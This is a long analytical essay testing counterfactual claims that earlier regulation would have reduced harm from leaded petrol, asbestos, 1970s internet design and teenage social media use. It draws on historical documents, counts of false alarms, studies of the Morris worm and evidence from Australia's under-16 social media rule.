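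For the next forty years, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors funded all the studies of the additive. Their main scientist, Robert Kehoe, first compared workers who handled it with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead was natural and harmless. When critics objected that everyone in the plant breathed the same air, he went to a remote Mexican village, found lead in the villagers and their utensils, and drew the same conclusion. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that human activity had raised lead in people's bodies to hundreds of times its pre-industrial level.

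### What people knew in 1925

Experts knew in 1925 that lead was a poison that builds up in the body. Rob De Jong of the United Nations Environment Programme understated this in 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol and he called the fuel a mistake "even if people may not have known it at the time". The campaigner Grace Burnham calculated that the sales Standard Oil expected within a year would spread 50,000 tons of lead over American streets, about a quarter of what American cars released each year at the peak in the 1970s. Nobody could show that small amounts would lower children's intelligence, but the warning was still far more specific than the one the designers of the early internet had about its security.

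Some opponents of a ban did not doubt the danger. Six days before the conference, Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, wrote privately that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted to end public use of lead, but he feared that human progress could not continue under such restrictions. By Levy's criteria, imagining that Hayhurst supported a ban is not a small change, because he had weighed the danger and accepted it.

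### Three actions open at the time

This section tests the claim stated earlier, that a national ban on the sale of leaded petrol in 1925 would have at least halved children's exposure by 1970. The table applies the four links to a ban and to two milder actions, and notes what supports each judgment.

| Action | Adopted? | Obeyed? | Halves children's exposure by 1970? | Nothing equally harmful instead? |
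|---|---|---|---|---|
| National ban on sale | Unlikely (documents) | Likely (inference) | Very likely while in force (later blood tests) | Uncertain (Swiss record, speculation) |
| Independent monitoring | Possible (documents) | Uncertain over decades (speculation) | Unlikely (history of measurement) | Likely (speculation) |
| Switch to alcohol blends | Very unlikely without a ban (documents) | Likely (inference) | Very likely (engine tests, later blood tests) | Uncertain (speculation) |

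A ban would have had precedents, since several cities and states had already banned leaded petrol, and New York City kept its ban for more than three years. Production had also stopped nationwide for over nine months, though the company did this voluntarily. But most of the health experts at the conference opposed a ban, and the committee expected the states, not the federal government, to enforce any rules.

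If a ban had passed, enforcing it would have been fairly easy, since one company controlled the additive. The ban's effect on exposure is the best-documented part of the argument, though the evidence comes from later decades. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that from 1976, blood lead in the American population fell closely in step with the use of lead in petrol. In Switzerland, children under ten averaged 125 micrograms of lead per litre of blood in 1980. A later study of 74 children found an average of 14.7, and its researchers attributed the drop mainly to unleaded petrol, according to Swissinfo's *Lead levels among Swiss drop sharply*.

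The Swiss record also shows how a ban might have failed. The Ethyl Export Corporation (1931) sent Kehoe a report to the Swiss health office by M. Cloetta, a Zurich professor. Cloetta advised against leaded petrol and thought only a study of about ten years could show whether it was safe. But *Bleistaub in der Luft* (Jecklin, 1955) reports that Swiss petrol had contained the additive since 1947, so holding out for about two decades did not protect the Swiss children of 1980.

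However, Switzerland is an imperfect guide to the United States because it imported cars and fuel from countries that had already chosen lead. An American ban might have pushed engine designers everywhere towards other fuels, but nobody can say how likely that was. Fairly generous probabilities are 0.2 for adoption, 0.9 for compliance, 0.95 for effect and 0.4 for the ban lasting without an equally harmful replacement. Multiplied together, they give the claim about a 7% chance of being true.

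**Independent monitoring** was the action that came closest to happening. The committee insisted that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money. Independent researchers would probably have challenged Kehoe's choice of comparison groups.

They would have struggled to find the harm to children, though. Researchers could not widely measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*. Even in 1972, when the US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed limiting lead in petrol on health grounds, its staff had difficulty finding scientists who would publicly support the rule, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. Monitoring might have brought the phase-out forward by some years, but probably not to the 1930s.

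The technical case for alcohol blends is well documented. In a panel in Needleman and Gee's chapter, the environmental historian Bill Kovarik describes how Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on petrol with 30% alcohol and praised its clean burning. By April 1925, Midgley and his superior were telling the press that no alternative to lead existed. Just before the conference, officials held back a government report showing that about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used other anti-knock additives, mostly alcohol. In American military tests in 1933, petrol with 20% alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol.

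The case that leaded petrol could have been stopped in 1925 is weakest on who would have switched to alcohol. Midgley estimated that alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, many times the price of petrol, and General Motors and its partners stood to earn much more from lead. In the 1930s about 2,000 filling stations sold an alcohol blend, but it cost dealers an extra penny to handle, and the plant supplying the alcohol closed by 1939. This failure is poor evidence of how alcohol would have done in a fair market, because the Ethyl Corporation refused to let dealers wholesale its lead additive if they also sold alcohol blends. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1940, but by then most American petrol contained lead.

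### Total harm and preventable harm

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that over 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children. It puts the total loss at 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person. The estimates are based on census figures and data on blood lead and leaded petrol consumption from 1940 to 2015 (Los Angeles Times, *Half of U.S. adults were exposed to harmful lead levels as kids*, 2022).

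The 824 million covers lead from every source, so it is not an estimate of what a ban in 1925 would have saved. American children also swallowed lead from paint, which the United States banned for indoor use only in 1971. The figure also doesn't show whether a ban would have lasted. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) reports that leaded petrol consumption rose rapidly in the early 1960s and peaked in the 1970s, so a ban that ended in 1947 would have missed most of the harm.

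Suppose, using invented shares, that petrol caused 70% of the loss, or 577 million IQ points. A permanent ban would have prevented all of that. A ban lasting until 1947 would have prevented only 58 million if a tenth of the petrol loss fell on children it protected. If that ban had a one in five chance of being adopted, the expected saving would be about 12 million. McFarland and colleagues counted only Americans alive in 2015, so the true total is larger than their figure.

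The timing suggests that later limits might have prevented more harm than a short-lived early ban would have. Limits that took effect in 1965, as researchers were gaining the means to measure the harm, would still have come before the peak. But refiners and carmakers had by then relied on lead for decades, so Collingridge's dilemma applies here too.

### The Dutch asbestos estimate

The European Environment Agency, the European Union's environmental information body, published *Late lessons from early warnings* in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. Needleman and Gee wrote their chapter for the second. The first volume covers 14 hazards, from radiation to the gases that damage the ozone layer. Contributors had to identify when the first credible warning came and when regulators acted. In the closing chapter, the agency reports that the gap was often decades and sometimes over a century.

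Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* contains one of the few numerical prevention claims in the 2001 volume. It reports an estimate that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have avoided some 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. The baseline is a Dutch government forecast of 52,600 victims and 67 billion guilders between 1969 and 2030, so the earlier ban would have prevented about 65% of the cases. It is plausible that the other 35% would still have occurred, because the cancer that asbestos causes in the lining of the chest appears on average about forty years after exposure, and a ban could not have helped people who had already breathed the dust.

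The estimate comes from a 1999 study for the campaign group Greenpeace Netherlands, which is no reason to reject it but does make its assumptions worth checking. The study assumes a ban already in force, which sets the probability of adoption to 1. The date is reasonable in terms of what was foreseeable, because most experts had accepted the link with cancer by 1964. Adoption was less certain. In 1967 the British medical journal *The Lancet* said it would be "ludicrous to outlaw" the material in all circumstances. If a Dutch ban in 1965 had one chance in five of passing, the expected number of victims avoided is 6,800.

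The study's figures also depend on safe replacements being available. Substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, and American oil refineries had used mineral wool as early as the 1940s, but a complete ban in 1965 would have been harder to meet. The cost of replacing asbestos must be subtracted from the 41 billion guilders to get the net saving. According to a sceptical review on Cambridge Network, blanket bans also burden householders, who must treat old ceiling boards with traces of asbestos as hazardous waste.

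### Cases chosen because the harm occurred

*Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) covers only hazards that proved real, so lessons drawn from its cases alone suffer from selection on the outcome. Suppose governments had received 100 warnings as serious as Henderson's, and 10 were right. In a book about those 10, ignoring a warning would lead to disaster every time. If 90 of the 100 had been right, a book about 10 of them would look the same, so a government could not learn from it how to treat the next warning.

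Let p be the share of warnings that are right, H the average harm that acting prevents, and C the average cost of restricting something harmless. Acting on every warning is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If 10 warnings in 100 are right, acting on every warning is worthwhile only if the average harm prevented is more than nine times as bad as a needless restriction. If 90 are right, the harm need only be more than a ninth as bad.

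Hayhurst wrote in a 1925 letter that the argument against lead might also apply to petrol itself and "the thousand and one other poisons" of modern life. Henderson wanted companies to prove such substances harmless before selling them, a rule that would have held back many useful products as well as lead. The best argument for acting in 1925 rests on a narrower rule against spreading a known cumulative poison through every city, which would have blocked far fewer harmless products.

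### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The editors of the 2001 volume asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, and received none they considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, then searched for such cases in the writings of critics of regulation. They called a case a regulatory false positive if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

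*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 volume, lists 88 alleged cases. The total comes from counting the entries in the full list.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
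| Restriction would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the slow approval of irradiated food, extra maize planted to offset expected losses from a crop disease that did little damage the next year, and the 1976 American swine flu vaccination campaign. The campaign reached 40 million people before officials stopped it because it was linked to a rare nerve disease, and the feared epidemic never came. The government spent over $100 million on the programme and paid $83 million in compensation. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced.

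Hansen and Tickner's definition makes false positives hard to find. It excludes the 32 unsettled cases, though some of those alarms may well be false. If all of them were, and regulators had acted on every one, the total would be 36 instead of 4. The definition also excludes public scares that did damage without any regulation, such as the MMR alarm, after which British vaccination rates fell. Excluding nuclear power is also debatable. Hansen and Tickner rejected it partly because new American reactors had become too expensive. That explains well why companies stopped ordering them, but it has little to do with whether the fear of accidents was exaggerated.

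Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the researchers had put some risks in the "real risk" category without any demonstrated harm, for instance because nobody had found a safe threshold or because regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions implied a danger. The 28 "real risks" include the flavouring monosodium glutamate alongside acid rain and industrial chemicals. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

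Even classifying every case correctly would not give the rate of false alarms. Hansen and colleagues drew their cases from lists by people who already believed regulators had overreacted, and the 2001 volume drew on hazards that had already caused harm, so neither is a fair sample of warnings. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to list every warning that reached one agency over several years, without looking at how any turned out, and then follow each for decades.

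## Internet security: was there a missed opportunity in the 1970s?

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, built so that the universities it funded could share computers. In 1973 two engineers, Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn, worked out how to link the ARPANET with radio and satellite networks. Their protocol, the set of rules that computers follow to exchange data, became TCP/IP and went into service on 1 January 1983. It sent data unencrypted and had no built-in way to verify the identity of users or machines.

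*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) called this history a "missed opportunity to secure the internet" and gave it as a reason to write AI rules early. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, had already written in a review of the March draft, published by the Internet Governance Project, that "there was no such opportunity."

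### The California report's case

The report, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned in September 2024, rests its internet case mainly on three pieces of evidence. In 1976 Theodore Linden wrote in a computing journal about 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. He blamed the complexity and disorganisation of operating systems, the software that runs a computer's other programs. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell, tried to count the computers on the internet by releasing a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A 2002 study described how the parties with a stake in the network had multiplied, and by then included commercial service providers and copyright owners. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the flaws had become locked in.

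Linden's article concerns operating systems, so it is weak evidence about the design of the network. The 2002 study supports the view that change had become harder, as Collingridge would expect, but it doesn't show that anyone could have secured the internet earlier.

The cost figures have a similar gap, since the share of losses that a better design in the 1970s would have prevented is unknown. The report puts the cost of the missed opportunity at "millions of dollars annually", and in the next sentence puts losses to consumers at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, or $190 billion to $860 billion in an economy of $21 trillion, about the size of America's in 2020. The source it cites, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is about cybercrime in general, so its estimate is a total, like the 824 million lost IQ points in the lead case.

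Bommasani and colleagues say that, to be rigorous, they "focus on specific critical junctures when regulation could have had a counterfactual impact", and they cite Tetlock and Belkin's book on counterfactuals. But choosing cases this way is a form of selection on the outcome, so the cases cannot show how often early rules make a difference. Their internet case also fails Levy's test of clarity, because they name no rule, agency or year.

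The report's other two main cases, tobacco and the energy industry, were also chosen because harm occurred. Three shorter cases, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, describe regulation that succeeded. None of these cases is about an early rule that failed or proved unnecessary, and some commenters on the draft objected to the lack of policy failures.

### Mueller's reply

Mueller's strongest argument is that regulators would have had to secure a system that did not yet exist, for uses nobody had thought of. He places the supposed opportunity around 1975, six years before engineers defined the Internet Protocol, ten years before the National Science Foundation began funding the network that connected universities, and fifteen years before the internet opened to the public. He calls the claim of a missed opportunity anachronistic reasoning because it projects present knowledge onto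 officials who could not have had it.

He also asks what the regulators would have regulated. If operating systems were the weak point in 1976, a rule for the network would not have addressed it, and a rule that covered everything would have had to apply to computer makers and the telephone monopoly too. He expects that even if officials had guessed some of the problems correctly, most of their remedies would not have solved them.

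Central control would also have had drawbacks. Governments sponsored an official international protocol, OSI, but it failed while internet engineers adopted whatever worked. Mueller thinks that under official control telephone companies would have protected their revenue, authoritarian governments would have blocked information they disliked, and copyright owners would have demanded limits on copying. The open design let the network grow quickly, and engineers dealt with flaws as they appeared. He concludes that, in general, anticipation works for "three or four years at most".

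The final report is slightly more cautious than the draft. Mueller quotes the draft as calling the worm a "catastrophic event" that "could have been avoided", and neither phrase appears in the final internet case. The final report keeps the "missed opportunity" and the statement that researchers had identified the vulnerabilities "decades earlier". Mueller ridicules that statement by counting back from 1988 to 1968, when there was no internet. The final report's summary of criticism does not mention his objections to the history.

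### Warnings and designs before 1976

The date in Mueller's joke, 1968, is close to that of a real warning. In October 1967 ARPA set up a task force on how to protect classified information in computers that many people used at once. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the task force's findings as *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), 18 years before the worm. "Decades earlier" is therefore nearly right for the insecurity of shared computers, though wrong for the internet.

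RAND's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) contained, by its own account, "no information not available in a well stocked technical library". The Defense Department still controlled its circulation, because readers would treat it as official policy, and did not declassify it until October 1975. Cerf and Kahn had published their internet design in May 1974, so civilian engineers who had not seen the report would have needed to learn the same lessons elsewhere.

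In a separate paper, *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, Ware (1970) argued that safeguards for personal files should come "before data banks proliferate widely and without control", and that this might take government regulation. The paper is about privacy, so it doesn't show that anyone proposed regulating networks, but it does show that a call for early rules need not be hindsight.

Engineers had also begun to build safer systems. Weissman's *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* describes the controls on a shared computer system, although the Defense Department had not approved it for classified work. MITRE's *Computer Security Bibliography* lists a Defense Department security manual from January 1973. An index of early computer security papers includes a March 1975 design for a security kernel on a popular minicomputer. A security kernel is a small core of an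 operating system that controls access to everything else.

*Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017) dates network encryption to about 1973, around the time the engineering firm BBN developed the Private Line Interface with ARPA funding. Yost, in *Computer Security, Part 2*, explains that the device sat at the edge of the network, between a computer and the network's switches, and that later encryption tools followed the same pattern. The ARPANET therefore had an encryption device about a decade before TCP/IP went into service.

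### Why the designers left encryption out

Vint Cerf has given several reasons why TCP/IP had no encryption. In Freshfields' *Turing with Vint and Whit*, a 2023 conversation with the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie, he said he began working with the US National Security Agency around 1975. Existing equipment encrypted a continuous stream on a single line, but a packet network splits data into pieces that may arrive out of order. Engineers solved that problem, but then had to deliver secret keys to everyone, which Cerf called "a nightmare".

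If every pair of users needs its own secret key, the number of keys grows roughly with the square of the number of users:

keys = n × (n − 1) / 2

If every pair of computers on a network needs its own secret key, a hundred computers need 4,950 keys. Whitfield Diffie wanted to protect about 100 million North American telephones, which would need about 5 quadrillion. A central office could instead issue a key for each conversation, but it could then refuse keys to people it wanted to keep out. In 1976, Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way around the problem, called public-key cryptography. Each user has one pair of keys and can make one of them public, so 100 million telephones need only 100 million pairs.

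Secrecy was another obstacle. Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start* reports that, according to Cerf, the best tools available to him belonged to a classified NSA project. "At the time I couldn't share that with my friends," he said. Diffie says that Larry Roberts, who funded the ARPANET, had proposed joint work on security to the NSA in 1972, but they could not agree because Roberts's office wanted open research and his NSA counterpart wanted only classified research.

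The reasons for not building in security were different after 1976. In South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*, Cerf says stopping to add public-key cryptography would have delayed a project he had already spent five years on. Most early users were students, who might have lost their keys and locked themselves out, so he doubts a secure network would have attracted enough of them. He also believed engineers could add security later.

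These recollections come from people who know how the story ended, and Cerf has a stake in defending his design. But the obstacles he describes were separate, so removing one would have left the others. If the NSA had released its tools in 1975, the designers would still have had to solve the problem of delivering keys. After public-key cryptography solved that problem on paper, the constraints of the deadline and the students remained. The designers considered encryption and decided against it, so by Levy's criteria a secure TCP/IP is not a small change.

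### What the Morris worm exploited

Programmers who took the worm apart in the days after the attack found four ways in.

| Way in | What the worm did | What would have closed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail program | Used a debugging feature that let a message carry commands for the computer to run | Switching the feature off before release |
| Program for looking up users | Sent more text than the program had reserved space for, overwriting its memory with the worm's own instructions | Checking the length of the text |
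| Passwords | Guessed them from users' names and a list of common words | Better passwords, and hiding the file of scrambled ones |
| Trusted machines | Logged in to computers that accepted certain others without a password | Requiring a password every time |

Encrypting traffic would not have stopped any of this. Encryption hides messages from eavesdroppers, but the worm did not spread by eavesdropping. Each infected computer would have encrypted the worm and sent it to the next one.

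Authentication would have helped little more. The worm's messages came from real computers that were allowed on the network, so they would have passed a check of each machine's identity. Even its password-free logins came from machines on the trusted list. Authentication does stop attackers who impersonate another machine, but the worm didn't need to. The California report's main example of harm therefore doesn't support the case for a safer network protocol.

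A safer operating system would have done more. If the system had limited each program to what its job required, the worm could still have taken over the program that looks up users, but it could not have used that program to connect to other machines and spread. Such limits would have helped less with the mail program, which has to connect to other machines, and hardly at all against a guessed password, which lets the intruder do everything the real user can.

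The worm could spread through any one of four openings, so preventing the attack would have required closing all of them. Suppose ARPA had paid reviewers to examine the software before release, and they had an 80% chance of finding and closing each one, independent of the others. The chance of closing all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Closing two or three would have slowed the worm and spared some machines. The claim that a review would have reduced the damage is therefore much safer than the claim that it would have prevented the attack.

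### How far ahead can anyone anticipate?

Mueller's limit of three or four years is too strict as a general rule. In 1925 Yandell Henderson predicted slow poisoning from leaded petrol, and in 1974 Molina and Rowland predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone. Both predictions were right decades ahead. The scientists could rely on how lead behaves in the body and how chlorine behaves in the stratosphere, which don't depend on what people decide to do with a technology.

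Warnings about general kinds of computer weakness stayed relevant much longer than anyone's knowledge of how people would use the machines. The Ware task force's concern about computers with many users still applied in 1988 and applies now. A detailed rule written for the shared computers of 1970 would have become outdated. Cerf chose a system with 4.3 billion internet addresses, more than the number of people then alive, and they still ran out. He says that proposing the far larger system that engineers later adopted would have been "laughable" at the time.

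Even with Mueller's limit, somebody could have acted before the worm, which came three years after the date he gives for the internet's opening to a broader public, 1985. Officials in 1985 would only have needed to ask what might happen when many more universities connected machines running the same software, not to foresee smartphones or online banking. ARPA had paid for much of the work on that software at the University of California, Berkeley. A condition in a research contract is also a much smaller change to history than a new regulator.

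Mueller's argument about central control has a similar weakness. He imagines governments imposing control on an open project, but the Defense Department already ran the project. Cerf set a mandatory deadline for the operators of earlier networks to switch to TCP/IP. The government also set rules for its own networks, including a ban on commercial traffic. OSI is good evidence against designing a protocol by international negotiation, but much weaker evidence about whether the agency paying for a network could have insisted on safer software.

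### Which claims survive

The evidence does not support the broad claim that policymakers in the 1970s could have secured the internet and prevented today's losses. A different network design would not have stopped the attack the report relies on, and the designers had several independent reasons to leave encryption out. Most of the uses that now attract criminals also came much later.

A secure network might have cost more than it saved. Diffie, who had more reason than most to want encryption, called it "incredibly lucky" that the designers lacked the means to build one, because a network that could exclude people would have excluded start-ups. Suppose a secure design had prevented a fifth of today's cybercrime losses. Using the report's range for those losses, that would be worth 0.2–0.8% of GDP a year. If the restrictions had also reduced the internet's contribution to the economy by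 1% of GDP, the country would have lost overall. Nobody has measured what share of the losses a secure design would have prevented or what share of GDP the restrictions would have removed.

The case for earlier encryption and authentication is partly sound. Public-key methods were available from 1977, so the designers had about six years to include them before TCP/IP went into service. Cerf's reply that security "is retrofittable" is fair, since secure web pages now use public-key cryptography. But retrofitting was slow. In 2012 he told Wired that engineers were only then installing a security extension for the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, which dates from the 1980s. Building in optional encryption by 1983 could plausibly have brought some of these protections forward by years, but it is much less certain that people would have used it, given Cerf's worries about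 students and their keys.

The claim is stronger for safer operating systems. Experts had described the weakness by 1970, working designs existed by 1975, and the government was both a large customer and a source of research money. The weakest part of the claim is adoption, because safer systems were slower to develop and research users wanted convenience. The Defense Department was still struggling to secure its own shared computers, so it probably would not have forced universities to do better.

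The most realistic opportunity came in the late 1980s. Cerf told Wired that he asked the Federal Networking Council, a committee of officials from the agencies that funded networks, to let him connect MCI Mail, a commercial email service, to the internet. The council agreed to a one-year test. Competitors demanded and got the same access, and three commercial internet providers soon followed.

The council could have required companies, for instance, to repair known flaws within a fixed time and report break-ins. This would have been a small change, since the council was already setting terms. The worm had also given it a reason to care about security at about the same time. Companies that broke the rules would have risked disconnection. The conditions would have prevented only some attacks, and the council's power over companies would have faded once commercial networks could carry traffic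 without the government's lines.

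## Social media and teenage mental health: would earlier age limits have helped?

About 9% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2012, and about 16% did in 2019, according to a yearly federal survey on drug use and health. Smartphones and social media spread among teenagers in the same years, and many people now say governments waited too long to restrict them.

People who think earlier age limits would have helped often blame the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which required American websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Social media companies later set their minimum age at 13 to avoid that duty. Edward Markey, who helped write the law as a congressman, has said he wanted 16 and accepted 13 as the best he could get.

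A testable version of the claim is that a minimum age of 16 for social media, in force from 1998, would have prevented at least a tenth of the rise in depression among Americans aged 13 to 15 between 2012 and 2019. Another version replaces the age limit with design rules introduced around 2012, such as a ban on showing minors how many likes a post has received.

It is doubtful that legislators would have adopted the higher limit in either version. Markey's allies had already tried for a higher age and failed, so by Levy's criteria a limit of 16 is not a small change. In addition, the 1998 debate was about data collection, and Facebook did not exist until six years later. By 2012 legislators could see the technology, but most of the rise in depression and nearly all the research on its causes came later.

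### Does social media cause depression?

Depressed teenagers may spend more time online because they are depressed, so a correlation between the two proves little about cause. Facebook's early rollout offers a way around this problem because a student's mood had no influence on when her college got access. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and added other colleges in stages until September 2006, when it opened to the public. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the opening dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. It used difference-in-differences, the method of the OxyContin studies, to compare colleges that had just gained Facebook with colleges whose access had not changed.

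Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to depression rising from 25 to 27 students in every hundred, or to about 22% of the effect of losing a job on mental health. The harm grew with exposure, and after five semesters students were about 32% more likely to have had a recent diagnosis of depression. Students who lived off campus suffered more, which fits the researchers' explanation that Facebook led people to compare their own lives with their classmates' flattering posts.

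Selective colleges got Facebook first, and their students already had worse mental health, so mental health might have been changing differently at colleges that got Facebook earlier and later, even without Facebook. The researchers therefore compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been able to use Facebook for different lengths of time. Those with longer access still had worse mental health. The survey did not ask who used Facebook, but about 85% of students with access had a profile.

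Braghieri and colleagues' study of Facebook and college students is good evidence of harm, but weaker evidence of what an age limit would have done. Nearly all the students were 18 or older, so a limit of 16 would not have covered them. Facebook at the time also lacked a feed of content and general photo sharing, as the blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out. Braghieri and colleagues calculate, under "relatively strong assumptions", that Facebook explains about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. People who quote that figure in favour of age limits apply it to a different group, and to a rule that would have delayed social media use rather than removed it.

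In deactivation experiments, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stay off a platform. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. A larger study by Allcott and others, published in 2025, covered the six weeks before the 2020 American election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram. Participants knew they were being paid to quit, which may have affected their answers. Their friends stayed online, so the experiments cannot measure what happens when a whole school class leaves together.

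Researchers who find "very small" associations often report numbers similar to the experimental results, but in different units. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, the square root of 0.004. A teenager whose use was one standard deviation above average would score, on average, 0.06 standard deviations lower on well-being. Their measure included screen use other than social media, and the correlation doesn't show that technology use lowered well-being, but the figure is about as large as the experimental ones. If the college result of two extra cases of depression per hundred people held for the roughly 12 million Americans aged 13 to 15, it would mean 240,000 more teenagers with depression.

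*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) studied the right age group for this question. It followed 1,195 Melbourne children with yearly surveys and compared those who used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one. A year later, 6.3 more in every hundred heavy users than light users had high depressive symptoms (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). For girls aged 12 and 13 the gap was 10.8, with a wider interval of 2.7 to 18.9. The researchers could adjust only for the differences between the two groups that they had measured. According to the Royal Children's Hospital's *Why Early Adolescence Matters*, they designed the study as a hypothetical evaluation of a ban, and the results do not suggest that social media is harmful for everyone.

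The youngest users had the largest estimated risks, and 12-year-olds were already below the existing age limit of 13. Better enforcement of that limit might therefore have brought some of the benefit that campaigners expect from raising it to 16.

### Haidt and Odgers

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case for a higher limit in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that between about 2010 and 2015 a childhood based on phones replaced one based on play, and that teenagers lost sleep, attention and time with friends as a result. He thinks social media harmed girls most. He also thinks parents cannot solve the problem one family at a time, because a child who quits while others stay loses touch with them. He therefore wants society to keep all children off social media until 16.

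In a 2024 review of Haidt's book in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he describes and had found no effects, small effects or mixed results. She argues that when studies do find a link over time, it mostly suggests that young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more or differently. She points to other causes of distress, including economic hardship, violence and the opioid epidemic, and fears that blaming phones will distract from them. She supports stricter content moderation and designs that take account of users' ages, but expects age bans to fail or backfire.

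The college study is evidence against Odgers's account of reverse causation, at least for students in 2004 to 2006. It also gives some support to Haidt's point about groups, since whole colleges joined at once. But an effect of 0.085 standard deviations is closer to what Odgers calls small than to one that could explain most of the rise by itself. Researchers have since tried to find common ground in a consensus statement on phones and social media.

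### Would companies and teenagers have obeyed?

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), asked eight services, including YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, how they had enforced the minimum age of 13 in the first half of 2024. It concluded that younger children could open accounts fairly easily because many services only asked users to state their age. A girl who claims to be 13 when she is ten will be recorded as 18 when she is 15, so a higher limit would not affect her.

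Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), a study of how children evade age checks, reports that no earlier law had put such a duty on platforms. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty.

The first figures, in the Australian regulator eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), count the accounts that companies closed to children in the first half of December. Because a child can have several accounts and can open new ones, this count doesn't show how many children lost access. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, before the under-16 rule and about three months after it.

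| Measure | Before the rule | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Sent messages or made calls online at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent unaware of the child's use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth. Half of those who still had one said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over. Only 7% had used software to disguise their location. Platforms' failure to check ages therefore explains more of the remaining accounts than children's workarounds do.

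eSafety had no comparison group, so it could not separate the rule's effect from other changes. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, compared teenagers just under 16 with teenagers just over 16, who should differ in little except whether the rule covers them. The estimated gap in daily use was 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −92 to +83. Only 87 teenagers were close enough to their sixteenth birthday to count in that estimate, and the researchers had planned the study to detect a gap of 45 points. The result is compatible with a large effect or with none.

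The study's simpler figures are weak evidence of some effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80% to 89% among those 16 and over. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the estimated effect is an 18-point reduction in daily use among the younger group, but the older group had only about 100 people.

Later evidence is no more encouraging. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, 105 of whom had kept or created an account. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in 2024.

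The rule may work better once regulators enforce it. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that eSafety is investigating five platforms and that the government plans to double the maximum fine. Barnes and colleagues note that visits to pornographic websites in Britain fell by 30–50% after age checks began. The Australian government has compared its rule to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026), and a drinking age can be useful even though many teenagers break it.

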